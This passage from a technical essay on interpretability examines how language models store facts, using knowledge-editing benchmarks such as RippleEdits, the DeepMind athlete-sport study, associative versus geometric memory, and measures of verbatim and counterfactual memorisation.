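The same approach works across languages. A researcher can edit the capital of Germany in English and then ask in French for the capital of "Allemagne". The edit's effect in French depends on how similar the two names' keys are at the edited layer. If other models share features across languages mainly in their middle layers, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, an edit there should carry over better than one near the input. "Allemagne" is a better test than "Paris" because English and French spell "Paris" the same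 way, so the model could give the edited answer from the familiar tokens alone.

### Six questions to ask after an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits that covers both kinds of propagation. Suppose an edit tells the model that Nicholas Carminowe is a sibling of the musician Prince. The benchmark has six criteria:

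- *Logical generalisation*: Prince should now be a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe.
- *Compositionality I*: the professions of Prince's siblings should now include that of Nicholas Carminowe.
- *Compositionality II*: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should include Nicholas Carminowe.
- *Subject aliasing*: Prince Roger Nelson should have the same new sibling.
- *Preservation*: Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling.
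- *Relation specificity*: Prince's mother should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. The aliasing score was at least 86.8 per cent for every combination of model, method and data. The other scores were usually much lower. ROME kept only 37.6 per cent of the facts about other relations in GPT-2 XL, which fits the observation that all questions about a subject can have the same key.

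Recent scores show the same contrast, but they also vary widely. Park and colleagues tested 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, used 120 edits from the same part of the benchmark, and the table gives their results for Llama 2 7B:

| Study and method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Aliasing | Preservation | Relation specificity |
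|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, AlphaEdit | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Park and colleagues, SUIT | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Park and colleagues, MEMIT | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Cao and colleagues, ROME | – | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.73 | – | 0.53 |
| Cao and colleagues, MEMIT | – | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.79 | – | 0.41 |

MEMIT's score for aliasing is 0.13 in one study and 0.79 in the other, so I would not compare methods across papers. Even within a paper, methods may be scored on different edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) started with 100 edits for each method, and between 18 and 99 passed the check that the edit had worked. It warns against comparing the averages without allowing for this.

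The reach formula may explain why compositionality II is so hard. The question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain Prince's name, so the edited key can't appear at the end of it. The model may identify the founder only after the edited layer, as in the small transformer that needed a second copy of each fact. In compositionality I, the question contains Prince's name, so the edit can at least act on the right key.

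This explanation doesn't fit Cohen and colleagues' original tests, in which ROME scored about 38 per cent on both kinds of composition in GPT-2 XL. Their data included less famous subjects and recent facts, and they selected the questions differently, but no one seems to have shown which difference matters.

### Why a missing consequence is weak evidence

When an edit fails to change a logical consequence of the edited fact, the model often does store the two facts separately in some sense. For example, it may have seen "Jill Biden is the First Lady" many times in training and have no need to derive it from the name of the president. But separate storage of two facts is weak evidence about whether the model uses shared features for presidents, spouses or countries. The failed edit also has several other possible explanations.

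The simplest reason an edited model fails a question that combines the new fact with another is that it doesn't know the other fact. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns that Keir Starmer is prime minister but has never learned who his siblings are. It can't name the prime minister's siblings however well the edit works. If a model knows the other fact for 60 per cent of the questions and combines two known facts correctly 70 per cent of the time, even a perfect edit will score only 42 per cent. Cohen and colleagues tried to exclude questions that relied on facts the model didn't know by checking its knowledge beforehand. Liu and colleagues kept them so that every method would face the same test.

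Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *ChainEdit* that RippleEdits takes its linking facts from an outside database, which may disagree with what the model has learned. If the model has learned the wrong city for a university, it can reason correctly from an edit about a graduate and still give an answer that the benchmark marks as wrong. Logic may also not determine a single right answer. If an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, either Alice's father or Carol's father might have to change.

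Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME in each of three models. The model gave its old answer in only 20.5 to 27 per cent of them. In the rest, it avoided answering, gave a different wrong answer, or produced unrelated text. If the model had stored the consequence as a separate entry that the edit left untouched, it should have given the old answer. Most failures therefore had another cause, which in some cases may have been general damage from the edit.

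Models can sometimes work out what follows from a new fact when it is in the prompt instead of the weights. Cohen and colleagues began prompts with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. With the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this method scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. The model evidently had many of the linking facts and could combine them, so ROME's failures on that model don't show that it couldn't work out the consequences. The result depends on the prompt, since another method that puts the edit in the prompt scored close to zero on composition in Cao and colleagues' tests.

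Dong and colleagues' method updates many more of the consequences of an edited fact. It takes logical rules from a database, keeps those that are generally true according to the language model, uses them to derive further facts, and edits those facts as well. In Llama 3 8B, this raised MEMIT's score for logical generalisation from 18.6 to 58.7 per cent, while success on the original edit fell from 99.8 to 90.0 per cent. The weights can therefore hold a more consistent set of facts, but the improvement isn't evidence of a shared feature, because the researchers edited the consequences directly.

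Reversals are better evidence for separate storage. Meng and colleagues say that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so that changing both takes two edits. If the memory uses subjects as keys, the first fact is stored under the Space Needle and the second under Seattle, so an edit to the first should leave the second unchanged. But the failure of one rank-one edit to change both facts doesn't rule out a shared record elsewhere in the network that both directions normally use.

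### Answers that are already in the edit

A correct answer after an edit can be misleading too. In RippleEdits, many of the expected answers appear in the edit itself. In the example about Prince, the answers for aliasing and compositionality II are both "Nicholas Carminowe". A model that has learned to produce that name whenever the topic is Prince will get the aliasing question right, and possibly the other, without reasoning.

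Liu and colleagues found that 31.9 per cent of the answers in their test set appeared word for word in the edit. Among the questions whose answers were supposed to change, the share was 46 per cent (1,373 of 2,959). They scored these separately, using a small model with about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer does not appear in the edit |
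|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Further training on the new fact | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| MEMIT, better of two versions | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |

Further training on the fact produced a large gain when the model could repeat part of the fact, and no gain when it could not. Averaging the two results would have wrongly suggested moderate propagation.

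PropMEND uses a second network, called a *hypernetwork*, to modify the gradient that the language model would get from training on the new fact. Liu and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on thousands of edits and rewarded changes that also led the model to answer questions about the fact's consequences correctly. They found that editing lower layers worked better than editing the usual top three, as one would expect if later layers still have to use the new fact in a second step.

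PropMEND shows that an edit to a model's weights can carry through to consequences of the edited fact that ordinary edits miss. On a second set of questions about well-known countries and other entities, it scored 64.0 per cent for the kinds of entities and relations it had trained on, but 17.7 per cent in the hardest test with new ones. PropMEND's hypernetwork may have learned how to connect particular relations, so the results don't show that the model already had a general mechanism for carrying edits through.

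### Whether an edit changes the stored fact

An edit can change a model's answer even when it is made in a layer that never stored the original fact. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle" when it processes "Space Needle", and an edit makes layer 15 add 8 to the score for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", but layer 5 still adds 3 to the score for "Seattle".

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as support for causal tracing, because edits worked best at the last token of the name and in the middle layers. They generalised best at layer 18, close to the peak that tracing found at layer 15. But Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, successful editing at layer 18 shows only that the layer *can* hold the fact. Cao and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Hase and others, *Does Localization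 Inform Editing?*, found causal tracing to be a poor guide to where interventions work.

Cao and colleagues compared models before and after successful edits, estimating how much each layer's output raised or lowered the scores of the new and old answers. Attention in the middle and late layers raised the new answer's score most, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old answer. The suppression fits the idea of an override, but the role of attention also fits Meng and colleagues' account, in which attention copies what an earlier MLP layer retrieves. The method can't distinguish between the two because it only breaks down the model's score, without changing anything in the model.

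A more direct check would be to remove a layer's contribution at the subject's name in the unedited model. If the model still answered "Seattle", that layer could not be the only place the fact was stored.

This objection weakens claims about where a fact is stored more than claims about whether items share features. Even an edit that only overrides the original fact acts on the subject's key. If an edit to one name carries over to an alias but not to other people, the name and its alias share something at the edited layer that the other people's names lack, wherever the original fact was stored. A failure to carry over is harder to interpret, because the two names might share a representation at another layer.

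The edit may also be only a shallow link between a name and an answer. In Cao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME produced the new answer every time for the original prompt, but its scores fell to 0.36 and 0.07 on two kinds of prompt that cast doubt on the new fact. However, a model might also give up a fact it learned in training when a prompt questions it, so researchers should first try the same kinds of prompt on the unedited model, using facts it already knows.

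### Whether small updates can carry logic

Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, question the assumption that a small change to a model's weights will carry through to the logical consequences of a fact. For a small change, the score of any statement changes by approximately

gradient of the statement's score · change in the weights

The gradient of a statement's score measures how the score responds to each weight. If two statements have similar gradients, almost any update that raises the score of one will raise the score of the other. Gradient similarity therefore extends the idea of reach to the whole network. For a single matrix W, an item's gradient is gkᵀ, where g measures how the score depends on the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is (g · g′)(k · k′), so it again depends on how similar the keys are. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy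 Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes gradient similarity as an indicator of whether an edit made with ROME or MEMIT will propagate.

An update that makes a statement more likely should make its negation less likely. For this to hold for every possible update, the gradients of the two scores must point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Chang and colleagues measured these gradients for the last layer and the output matrix in three recent open models and found cosines of about +0.85. If the two gradients have equal length, a step along the statement's gradient that raises its score by 1 would also raise the score of its negation by about 0.85. The gradients seem to reflect the words, which are nearly the same in a statement and its negation, more than the logic.

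Chang and colleagues prove that no arrangement of the gradients can meet the requirement in general for two-step questions. A two-step question depends on two facts, p *and* q. The gradient for "p and q" would have to be *bilinear*, meaning that it is proportional to the gradient of each fact when the other stays fixed. Negating a fact reverses the sign of its gradient, so negating both facts would reverse the sign twice and leave the gradient for "p and q" unchanged. The model would then have to treat "p and q" and "neither p nor q" the same way, which is absurd.

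An edit's failure to change answers that depend on the edited fact does not show that the model stores each fact separately. A model could use the same features for every fact about birthplaces and still fail to update its answers to two-step questions after a small edit, because small edits don't automatically change what follows from the edited fact.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof concerns only what would hold for *every* small update. A carefully chosen update may still propagate, and so may a larger one, for which the approximation fails. PropMEND is an attempt to learn such updates, and its poor results on new relations suggest that they are hard to find in general. The proof also doesn't show that failures on aliases are unavoidable. "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" need the same answer, so an edit to one would carry over to the other if their gradients were similar,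 and a single shared key would make them similar.

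## Recognising item-by-item storage of facts

Finding one direction that changes the outputs of many held-out items as predicted is enough to show that a model shares a feature across them. Separate storage is harder to show, because a test that finds nothing may have used the wrong direction, layer or position, and an edit can fail for many other reasons. Researchers therefore need positive evidence of separate storage. For facts, some of that evidence can come from arithmetic, before examining the model's internals.

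### Counting the bits

Suppose a model gives the right sport for 1,500 athletes, and that baseball, basketball and American football are equally common among them. Specifying one of three equally likely sports takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. If neither the names nor the other athletes help to predict an athlete's sport, the model must store at least 1,500 × log₂ 3 ≈ 2,380 bits about them, no matter how thoroughly it mixes the facts together in its weights.

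If the ending of an athlete's name determined their sport, and there were 20 endings, storing one of the three sports for each ending would take only 20 × log₂ 3 ≈ 32 bits, plus whatever the model needs to recognise the endings. A model that had learned this rule would also give the right sport for new athletes.

Most real cases fall in between. If the ending gives the right sport for 80 per cent of the athletes, the model also has to store the exceptions. Marking which athletes are exceptions takes about 0.72 bits per athlete, or 1,083 bits. Each of the 300 exceptions needs one more bit to choose between the two remaining sports. Including the rule itself, the total is about 1,415 bits, or 60 per cent of the full list. Sharing saves space whenever the rule and its exceptions take fewer bits than the list. An ending that was right only a third of the time would save no space, because it would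 be no better than a guess.

When the facts are unrelated, the model stores about 1.58 bits for each athlete that serve no other athlete, so its storage is item-specific. But it can spread those bits over thousands of weights that also hold the bits for other athletes. The bit count therefore measures how much item-specific information the model holds, but doesn't show whether a researcher could edit the fact about one athlete without affecting the others.

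### How much a model can memorise

Saving bits matters more if a model has little spare capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of language models in *How much do language models memorize?*. They define a text as memorised to the extent that the model's predictions let one encode it in fewer bits.

One study trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Encoding a sequence without a model takes 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. The sequences contain no pattern, so a model can reduce this number only by memorising them. As the training set grew, the number of memorised bits rose to a ceiling of about 3.6 per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorised about 25 million bits, enough to store about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of training raised the average only from 3.51 to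 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 2,380 bits for the athletes would fill only about 660 parameters, so any pressure to save space comes from the rest of the training text.

When the models were trained on ordinary text, their performance on new text got worse as the amount of training data approached their capacity and improved quickly once it exceeded that capacity, a pattern known as *double descent*. Morris and colleagues mention a theory that a model which can no longer store data points individually has to share information between them, and so begins to generalise. The timing of the improvement fits this theory, but they did not look inside the models for shared features.

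Limited capacity is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to share features across items. The transformer that learned modular addition had enough capacity to memorise all its training sums, and did so before it came to rely on shared frequencies. Random sequences have no common structure to share, so a model that runs out of capacity while memorising them fails to learn the rest.

### The sports of 1,500 athletes

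The athlete example comes from Google DeepMind's 2023 study "Fact Finding". The team used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model they found that could name the sport for a large number of athletes. From a list of several thousand athletes, they kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent.

This selection makes the bit count less reliable. As the team points out, if the model guessed at random for 1,000 unknown athletes, about 333 guesses would be right. The 50 per cent threshold should exclude many of those, but a model that confidently applied a crude rule could still pass it. If a model always went by the surname, the selection would remove the athletes for whom this failed, and the model would seem to know all the others individually. To estimate how much a model has memorised, one should choose the athletes before looking at its answers.

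Google DeepMind checked whether the names hinted at the sport. A probe on the last token of the name predicted the sport better than an uninformed guess, so the task was not pure memorisation. The team still judged that such hints could not explain most of the model's performance, which seems plausible for names like "Michael Jordan".

The next step was to isolate the part of the model that finds the sport. Late attention heads read it from the position of the last name token, so the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a simple linear readout. They then removed the text before the name, and the attention in layer 2 and above. The accuracy after each step was as follows:

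| Version of the model | Accuracy on the selected athletes |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100% |
| Linear readout from layer 16 | 98% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 on, best stopping layer | 94% |
| The same, stopping after layer 6 | 85% |

When a name has two tokens, the input to this reduced model is the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. Five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, turn the sum into a score for each sport. The layers identified the right sport 86 per cent of the time, and the team then tried to work out how.

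### Neurons that recognise a name

A sum of two vectors is an awkward input for a lookup. If a neuron responded to it linearly, its responses f would satisfy

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

If the layers were purely linear, a neuron that responded to the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan". The layers have to use their non-linear functions to tell these combinations apart.

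Google DeepMind first tested *single-step detokenisation*, the hypothesis that many individual neurons each respond to certain full names and output all the facts the model stores about those people. For example, a neuron computing ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) outputs 1 if both names are present and 0 if only one is. Such neurons would have made storage by name easy to recognise, but the hypothesis failed three tests.

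If each neuron worked directly from the name, the five layers would not depend on one another's output. The team replaced the signal from each layer to each later one with its average value, and performance fell considerably, especially when the signal came from layer 2. A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true, because layer 2 might change every name in some fixed way that later layers are adapted to.

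Neurons that recognise Michael Jordan should also matter equally for every fact about him. The team collected nine facts that the model knew about Jordan and measured how much removing each neuron affected each fact. The effects on different facts were almost unrelated. The only moderate correlation was between two facts whose answers were years (1984 for the NBA draft and 1992 for the Olympics).

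The remaining test asked where the model combines the first name with the surname. For each neuron, the team calculated the *non-linear excess*:

excess = (both names) − (surname only) − (first name only) + (neither)

Each term is the neuron's average activation for names of that kind. If the four averages are 5, 2, 1 and 0, the excess is 2. A neuron that only added the effects of the two names would have an excess of 0. For the median neuron among those that directly affected the sport readout, about 23 per cent of the excess arose in the neuron's own non-linear function. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so much of the combining must have happened in earlier layers. The team warns against relying too heavily on this measure, which required many subjective choices.

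### Hashing the name before looking it up

The team's other hypothesis was *hash and lookup*. The early layers would turn each name into an almost arbitrary vector (a hash), nearly at right angles to the vectors for other names, including names with the same surname. Later layers would map each of these vectors to a sport. This is close to a literal lookup table. In its strict form, the hypothesis makes predictions that the team could check:

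| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A probe can't detect the sport until the lookup starts | Accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5 |
| Early layers treat known and unknown names alike | Known names produced larger MLP outputs, even in layer 1 |
| Early layers break up the sum of first name and surname | Most MLP outputs were 60–70% of the way to losing the additive pattern |

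The first two results rule out the strict hypothesis. A weaker version is still possible, in which the early layers mostly hash the name but also carry some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. Google DeepMind found this version extremely hard to falsify.

One neuron in layer 5 was at least partly interpretable, as it responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. When a baseball player and another athlete are picked at random, it is more active for the baseball player about 89 per cent of the time. Fixing this neuron at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Many athletes therefore share this neuron, but it doesn't respond only to baseball. It was also active on the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

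The team used this neuron to test for information specific to each athlete. They removed from one athlete's vector everything that the vectors for about 1,500 other athletes could reproduce. The neuron could still distinguish baseball players using only what remained, with a score of about 60 per cent, where chance is 50. This looked like evidence that the neuron responded to information specific to each player.

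They later realised that the result did not support this conclusion. Suppose every baseball player's vector consists of a shared direction of length 1 and random noise of length 10. Averaging 400 players reduces the noise only to 10/√400 = 0.5, which is still half as long as the shared direction. Removing the other athletes' vectors can then leave some of the shared direction behind. The same problem can affect any test that subtracts an estimate of what the items share and treats the rest as item-specific.

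### Whether a lookup has meaningful steps

After these attempts, the team argued that the search had been unlikely to succeed because pure memorisation has no relevant macrofeature for an intermediate state to represent.

The team's probe results pose a problem for this argument. The team trained the probes on 80 per cent of the names, and the probes worked on the other 20 per cent, with accuracy rising from layer to layer. The intermediate layers must therefore have held a common direction for the sport, at first weakly and then more strongly. "Partly found answer" meaningfully describes such a state. Google DeepMind excludes features that appear only after the lookup, but when a lookup happens gradually over five layers, there is no clear boundary between before and after.

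A lookup can also have a meaningful organisation even if its inputs have no useful general properties. For example, the network might hash the input in one stage and look up the answer in another, or it might add up weak guesses from thousands of neurons. Google DeepMind accepts that such organisation may exist, but objects that there are endless hypotheses of this kind and no efficient way to search them. This is a good reason to expect the work to be difficult, but it doesn't rule out finding such organisation.

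The argument also covers only one kind of fact at a time. A model has to answer many kinds of questions about the same people, and it could use a general process to select the right fact even if every fact is arbitrary. Two recent studies used artificial facts that a model could not predict from one another, and both found structure that a plain lookup table would not have.

### Isolated links that form a map

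The usual mathematical picture of a lookup is *associative memory*. Every entity u has a random vector Φ(u), nearly at right angles to all the others, and a matrix W stores the links between entities:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W is the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all linked pairs

Each link adds its own term to W, and the vectors contain no information about the links. The score is high only for pairs that occurred together in training.

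*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with *geometric memory*. In its simplest form there is no separate table, and the score for two entities is the dot product of their vectors, score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v). The model has to arrange the vectors so that linked entities lie close together. Suppose A is linked to B, B to C and C to D, and the model places them at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees on a circle of radius 1. Linked pairs then score 0.87. A and C, which never occurred together, score 0.5, and A and D score 0. The vectors show how many links apart any two entities are, although no training example contained that information.

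The experiment used graphs in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central point, like railway lines from a main station. Transformers learned every link between neighbouring stations, in both directions. For 75 per cent of the lines, they also learned to name the first station when given the last. The test used the other lines, for which they had seen only the individual links. Accuracy reached 100 per cent on some graphs of up to 50,000 stations.

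With an associative memory, the model would have to follow six to ten links in succession without having practised the steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that this would be extremely hard to learn from the final answer alone. The model seems to have used an easier method, because the first and last stations of a line had similar embeddings. The same pattern appeared in models that learned only the links, so memorising isolated links was enough to make these embeddings similar.

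A bit count can show when sharing features saves space, but not whether a model will share them. The models Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained learned the geometric form, even though it saves little space. Graphs of this kind have about as many links as nodes, and the researchers calculate that the associative form takes at most twice as much space as the geometric one. When they froze the embeddings of the same small architectures, which forced the models to memorise associatively, the models succeeded. On tiny graphs, an associative solution took about two training steps, against about 100 for the geometric one. Neither a lack of capacity nor ease of learning explains the result, and the researchers leave its cause in deep networks as an open question.

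These results come from abstract graphs. The transformers' embeddings were also less orderly than those of a simpler two-layer network, so Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect a mixture of both kinds of memory. They consider the associative account sufficient for unconnected facts. The athletes' sports are close to that case. A map linking each athlete to one of three sports would have only three clusters, and knowing an athlete's cluster is the same as knowing the sport.

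### Subjects as sums of their attributes

In the other study, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 subjects. The facts covered up to 16 relations, such as birthplace or occupation. Within each relation, every subject had a different answer from a common pool of 4,096, so no fact helped to predict any other.

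In their account, a subject's vector is approximately a sum of vectors for its attributes:

Ann ≈ (London as birthplace) + (physicist as occupation) + (English as language)

The MLP then selects the part that answers the question, which it could do with a ReLU. If the word "birthplace" subtracts a large number from the occupation and language parts, the ReLU sets them to zero and only London remains. The MLP does not need to store any facts about Ann, and the same few neurons can work for every subject.

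Several results support this account:

- A single linear map for each relation recovered the right attribute from the vectors of subjects left out when fitting the map.
- When the experimenters changed one attribute inside the model, the answer to that question followed the change, while the answers about other relations mostly stayed the same.
- They froze the trained model, invented entirely new facts, and calculated new subject vectors from the linear maps. The old MLP answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so it can't have been a store of the old ones.

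In the control models, the subject vectors stayed random during training, and the linear maps recovered nothing from them. These models could still memorise the facts, but for 16 relations they needed vectors of at least 512 numbers, compared with 128 for models that could learn their vectors.

Ravfogel and colleagues also found a difference that can be detected from a model's outputs alone. They made the vectors too small to hold all the facts and classified the errors. In 78 to 84 per cent of errors, the model gave an attribute of the right subject for the wrong relation, such as Ann's occupation instead of her birthplace, compared with 0.37 per cent expected by chance. In models with frozen random vectors, the share was 39 per cent, compared with 84 per cent in models without frozen vectors that were about as accurate. The share of these errors is therefore evidence about how a model stores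 its facts, although nobody has yet established that the test works on ordinary language models.

The random facts satisfy Google DeepMind's definition of pure memorisation, but the model still has intermediate states with a clear meaning. The argument does apply to the table of subject vectors, where each subject has its own row. This table stores the facts, which take up to about 786,000 bits with 16 relations and at most 12 bits per answer, and it has no shorter description than a list. The MLP that reads the table does have a shorter description.

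### Building an MLP from a list of facts

Associative memory can be a precise theory of how MLPs store facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) and *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculate MLP weights directly from lists of facts. For F facts with V possible answers, the number of parameters any model needs grows at least in proportion to F × log V. The constructed MLPs come close to this limit under suitable conditions, and trained networks seem to as well.

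The simplest version is a *Hebbian memory*. If fact i pairs a key kᵢ with a value vᵢ, the matrix is the sum of vᵢkᵢᵀ over all the facts. Retrieving fact i gives

output = vᵢ(kᵢ · kᵢ) + sum over the other facts of vₜ(kₜ · kᵢ)

The first term is the *signal*, and the rest is *cross-talk* from other facts. With random keys and values of length 1 in 100 dimensions, the signal gives the right answer a score of about 1. With 1,000 facts, cross-talk adds a random error of roughly 0.3 to each score. With 10,000 facts, the error is about 1, so the memory becomes unreliable. The MLP constructions reduce cross-talk by first passing the keys through a wide layer of neurons.

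Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP is equivalent to a memory of this kind, under a mild condition on the stored examples. The output for a new input is a weighted sum of the outputs for the stored ones, with weights that depend on the similarity of their neuron activations:

similarity = φ(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(z)

Here φ gives the neuron activations, and C is the average of φφᵀ over the stored examples. The same kind of product determined how far a rank-one edit spread to other inputs. But the theorem covers any MLP, including the one in Ravfogel and colleagues' model, which only selects attributes, so it can't show that a particular MLP stores items separately. The similarity between activations for different items is more informative.

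Both studies tried editing facts by *MLP swapping*, which replaces the old MLP with a new one built from the corrected list of facts, rather than adjusting the old weights. Dugan and colleagues report that one-layer transformers gave the new facts accurately after the swap, and that their loss on tokens unrelated to the facts rose by only about 3 per cent. Garcia and colleagues report a nearly perfect score for changing the intended facts and no others. Earlier methods fell to scores as low as about 30 per cent when the edit covered 10 per cent of the facts.

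A successful swap shows that the MLP stores the facts and that the rest of the transformer can use a replacement MLP. It doesn't show that each fact has its own place inside the MLP, since the swap replaces all of them together. The method also requires a complete list of the facts, which nobody has for an ordinary language model, and a layer that does little besides store them.

### What each account predicts for an edit to one attribute

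Suppose a researcher wants to move Ann's birthplace from London to Paris. Associative memory and sums of attributes predict different results for several changes:

| Change | Associative memory in the MLP | Subject as a sum of attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the MLP with one built for new facts | The answers change to the new facts | The model loses its way of selecting attributes |
| Keep the MLP and give Ann a new vector made from new attributes | The MLP has no entry for the new vector | The answers follow the new attributes |
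| Take the London-to-Paris change found for Ann and add it to Ben's vector, if he was also born in London | Ben's birthplace does not become Paris | Ben's birthplace becomes Paris |

The last row is the test for a shared feature. As with first letters, the researcher has to make the change before the MLP, because a change made after it would work for Ben whether the model uses a shared feature or stores each item separately.

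The edit's effect on Ann's other attributes is a less reliable guide. In a sum, changing the birthplace part should not affect her occupation. An associative memory with separate keys for "Ann, birthplace" and "Ann, occupation" gives the same result. If the key depends only on her name, as in ROME, the edit may affect her occupation too.

The accounts also differ on which other people an edit to the MLP should affect. If keys are random, they overlap very little, so the effect on other people should be small and unrelated to what they have in common with the person edited. If vectors are sums of attributes, a second English-speaking physicist shares two of Ann's three parts, and the cosine similarity of their vectors is 2/3 when the parts are perpendicular and of equal length. An edit keyed to Ann's vector could therefore affect this person more than it affects a French-speaking painter.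 Park and colleagues found that common directions cause most of an edit's effect on similar subjects, which fits sums of attributes better than random keys.

A map of links, as in the railway experiment, would be harder to edit than a sum of attributes. In the example with A, B, C and D on a quarter of a circle, adding a link between A and D would turn the chain into a ring. The model would then have to spread all four points around the whole circle to keep neighbours closest together, even though only one link is new. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that geometric memory makes editing harder for this kind of reason, but they did not test it.

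For ordinary language models, the evidence for sums of attributes is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token of a subject's name and tested them on real facts that three pretrained models had learned. In the best layer, the probes ranked the right answer first for 53 to 55 per cent of the facts, while always choosing the most common answer would have been right for 14 to 18 per cent. The probes did best about three quarters of the way through the network and worse at the embedding. In the athlete study, too, the sport became easy to read only after several MLP layers.

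A pretrained model may therefore use associative memory in its early MLP layers and sums of attributes in later ones. If so, an edit calculated to change one baseball player's sport should have little effect on the model's answers about other players when applied at layer 2, but should change the sport for most of them by about layer 6.

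## Testing whether recited text has storage of its own

A model that recites the first page of a novel word for word must have learned it from copies of that page, because the text doesn't follow from any rule. Recited text therefore seems to be the clearest case of item-specific storage. But reciting it also takes grammar, spelling and common phrases, which the model uses for everything else it writes. Researchers therefore have to separate what the model learned from the passage from what it could have produced without seeing it, and then check whether the weights that store the passage-specific part are used only for that passage.

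### Recalled text and guessed text

Researchers usually say a model has memorised a passage *verbatim* if it reproduces the rest exactly when given the opening. In a common version of the test, the model receives 32 tokens of a training text and has to produce the next 32, always choosing the most probable token.

A model can pass this test without having memorised the passage. If the opening is a table with rows numbered 265 and 266, the model can predict that the next row is 267. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined the rarest passages that Pythia 6.9B appeared to have memorised. They found that 54 per cent followed a template whose variable parts were already in the opening, and 21 per cent were variants of other texts, with differences such as spacing. Another 17 per cent continued a pattern such as a number series, and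 8 per cent combined frequent phrases. In their printed examples, a copy of the model saved before the passage appeared in training could already produce it, or something close to it.

Huang and colleagues also trained the model on new passages that it saw only once. When they trained with batches of 128 texts, the model could recite at most about 12 tokens of a passage on average, and about 5 when they had shuffled the passage's tokens. Real training used larger batches, which weaken the effect of each text. They conclude that models of this size are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage from a single exposure.

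### Comparing models trained with and without a passage

*Counterfactual memorisation* measures what a model learned from the passage itself. It compares models trained on similar data, some with the passage and some without it:

memorisation = average loss on the passage without it in training − average loss with it

If loss is measured in bits, the information a passage supplied is the loss on it from models that never saw it minus the loss from models trained on it. Suppose models that never saw a 50-token passage need 3 bits per token to encode it, or 150 bits, while models trained on it need 10 bits in total. The passage then supplied 140 bits, which is very little for a model that can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter.

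Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) introduced the measure for language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They used the share of next tokens predicted correctly instead of the loss. They trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so roughly 100 had seen any given document and 300 had not. Models that had seen a news report in capital letters correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that had not. For reports on share options that all followed one template, the difference was about 4 points.

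A score can be low because the text is easy to guess, because it is so hard that even the models trained on it can't predict it, or because the training data contains near-copies. Among documents with near-copies, the score fell as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. If a software licence occurs a thousand times, leaving out one copy changes almost nothing, even if the model has stored the licence word for word, so a test of item-specific storage should leave out every copy.

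The score can also be too high, because a model that keeps training on the same data eventually gets worse at predicting texts it hasn't seen, which widens the gap. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an alternative, *contextual memorisation*, which uses the lowest loss on the passage that a model trained without it reaches at any point. If that loss falls to 2.0 and then rises to 2.6, while the model trained on the passage ends at 0.5, the gap is 1.5 instead of 2.1. This correction would probably lower Zhang and colleagues' scores, since their models trained for 60 passes and began to overfit around the fifth.

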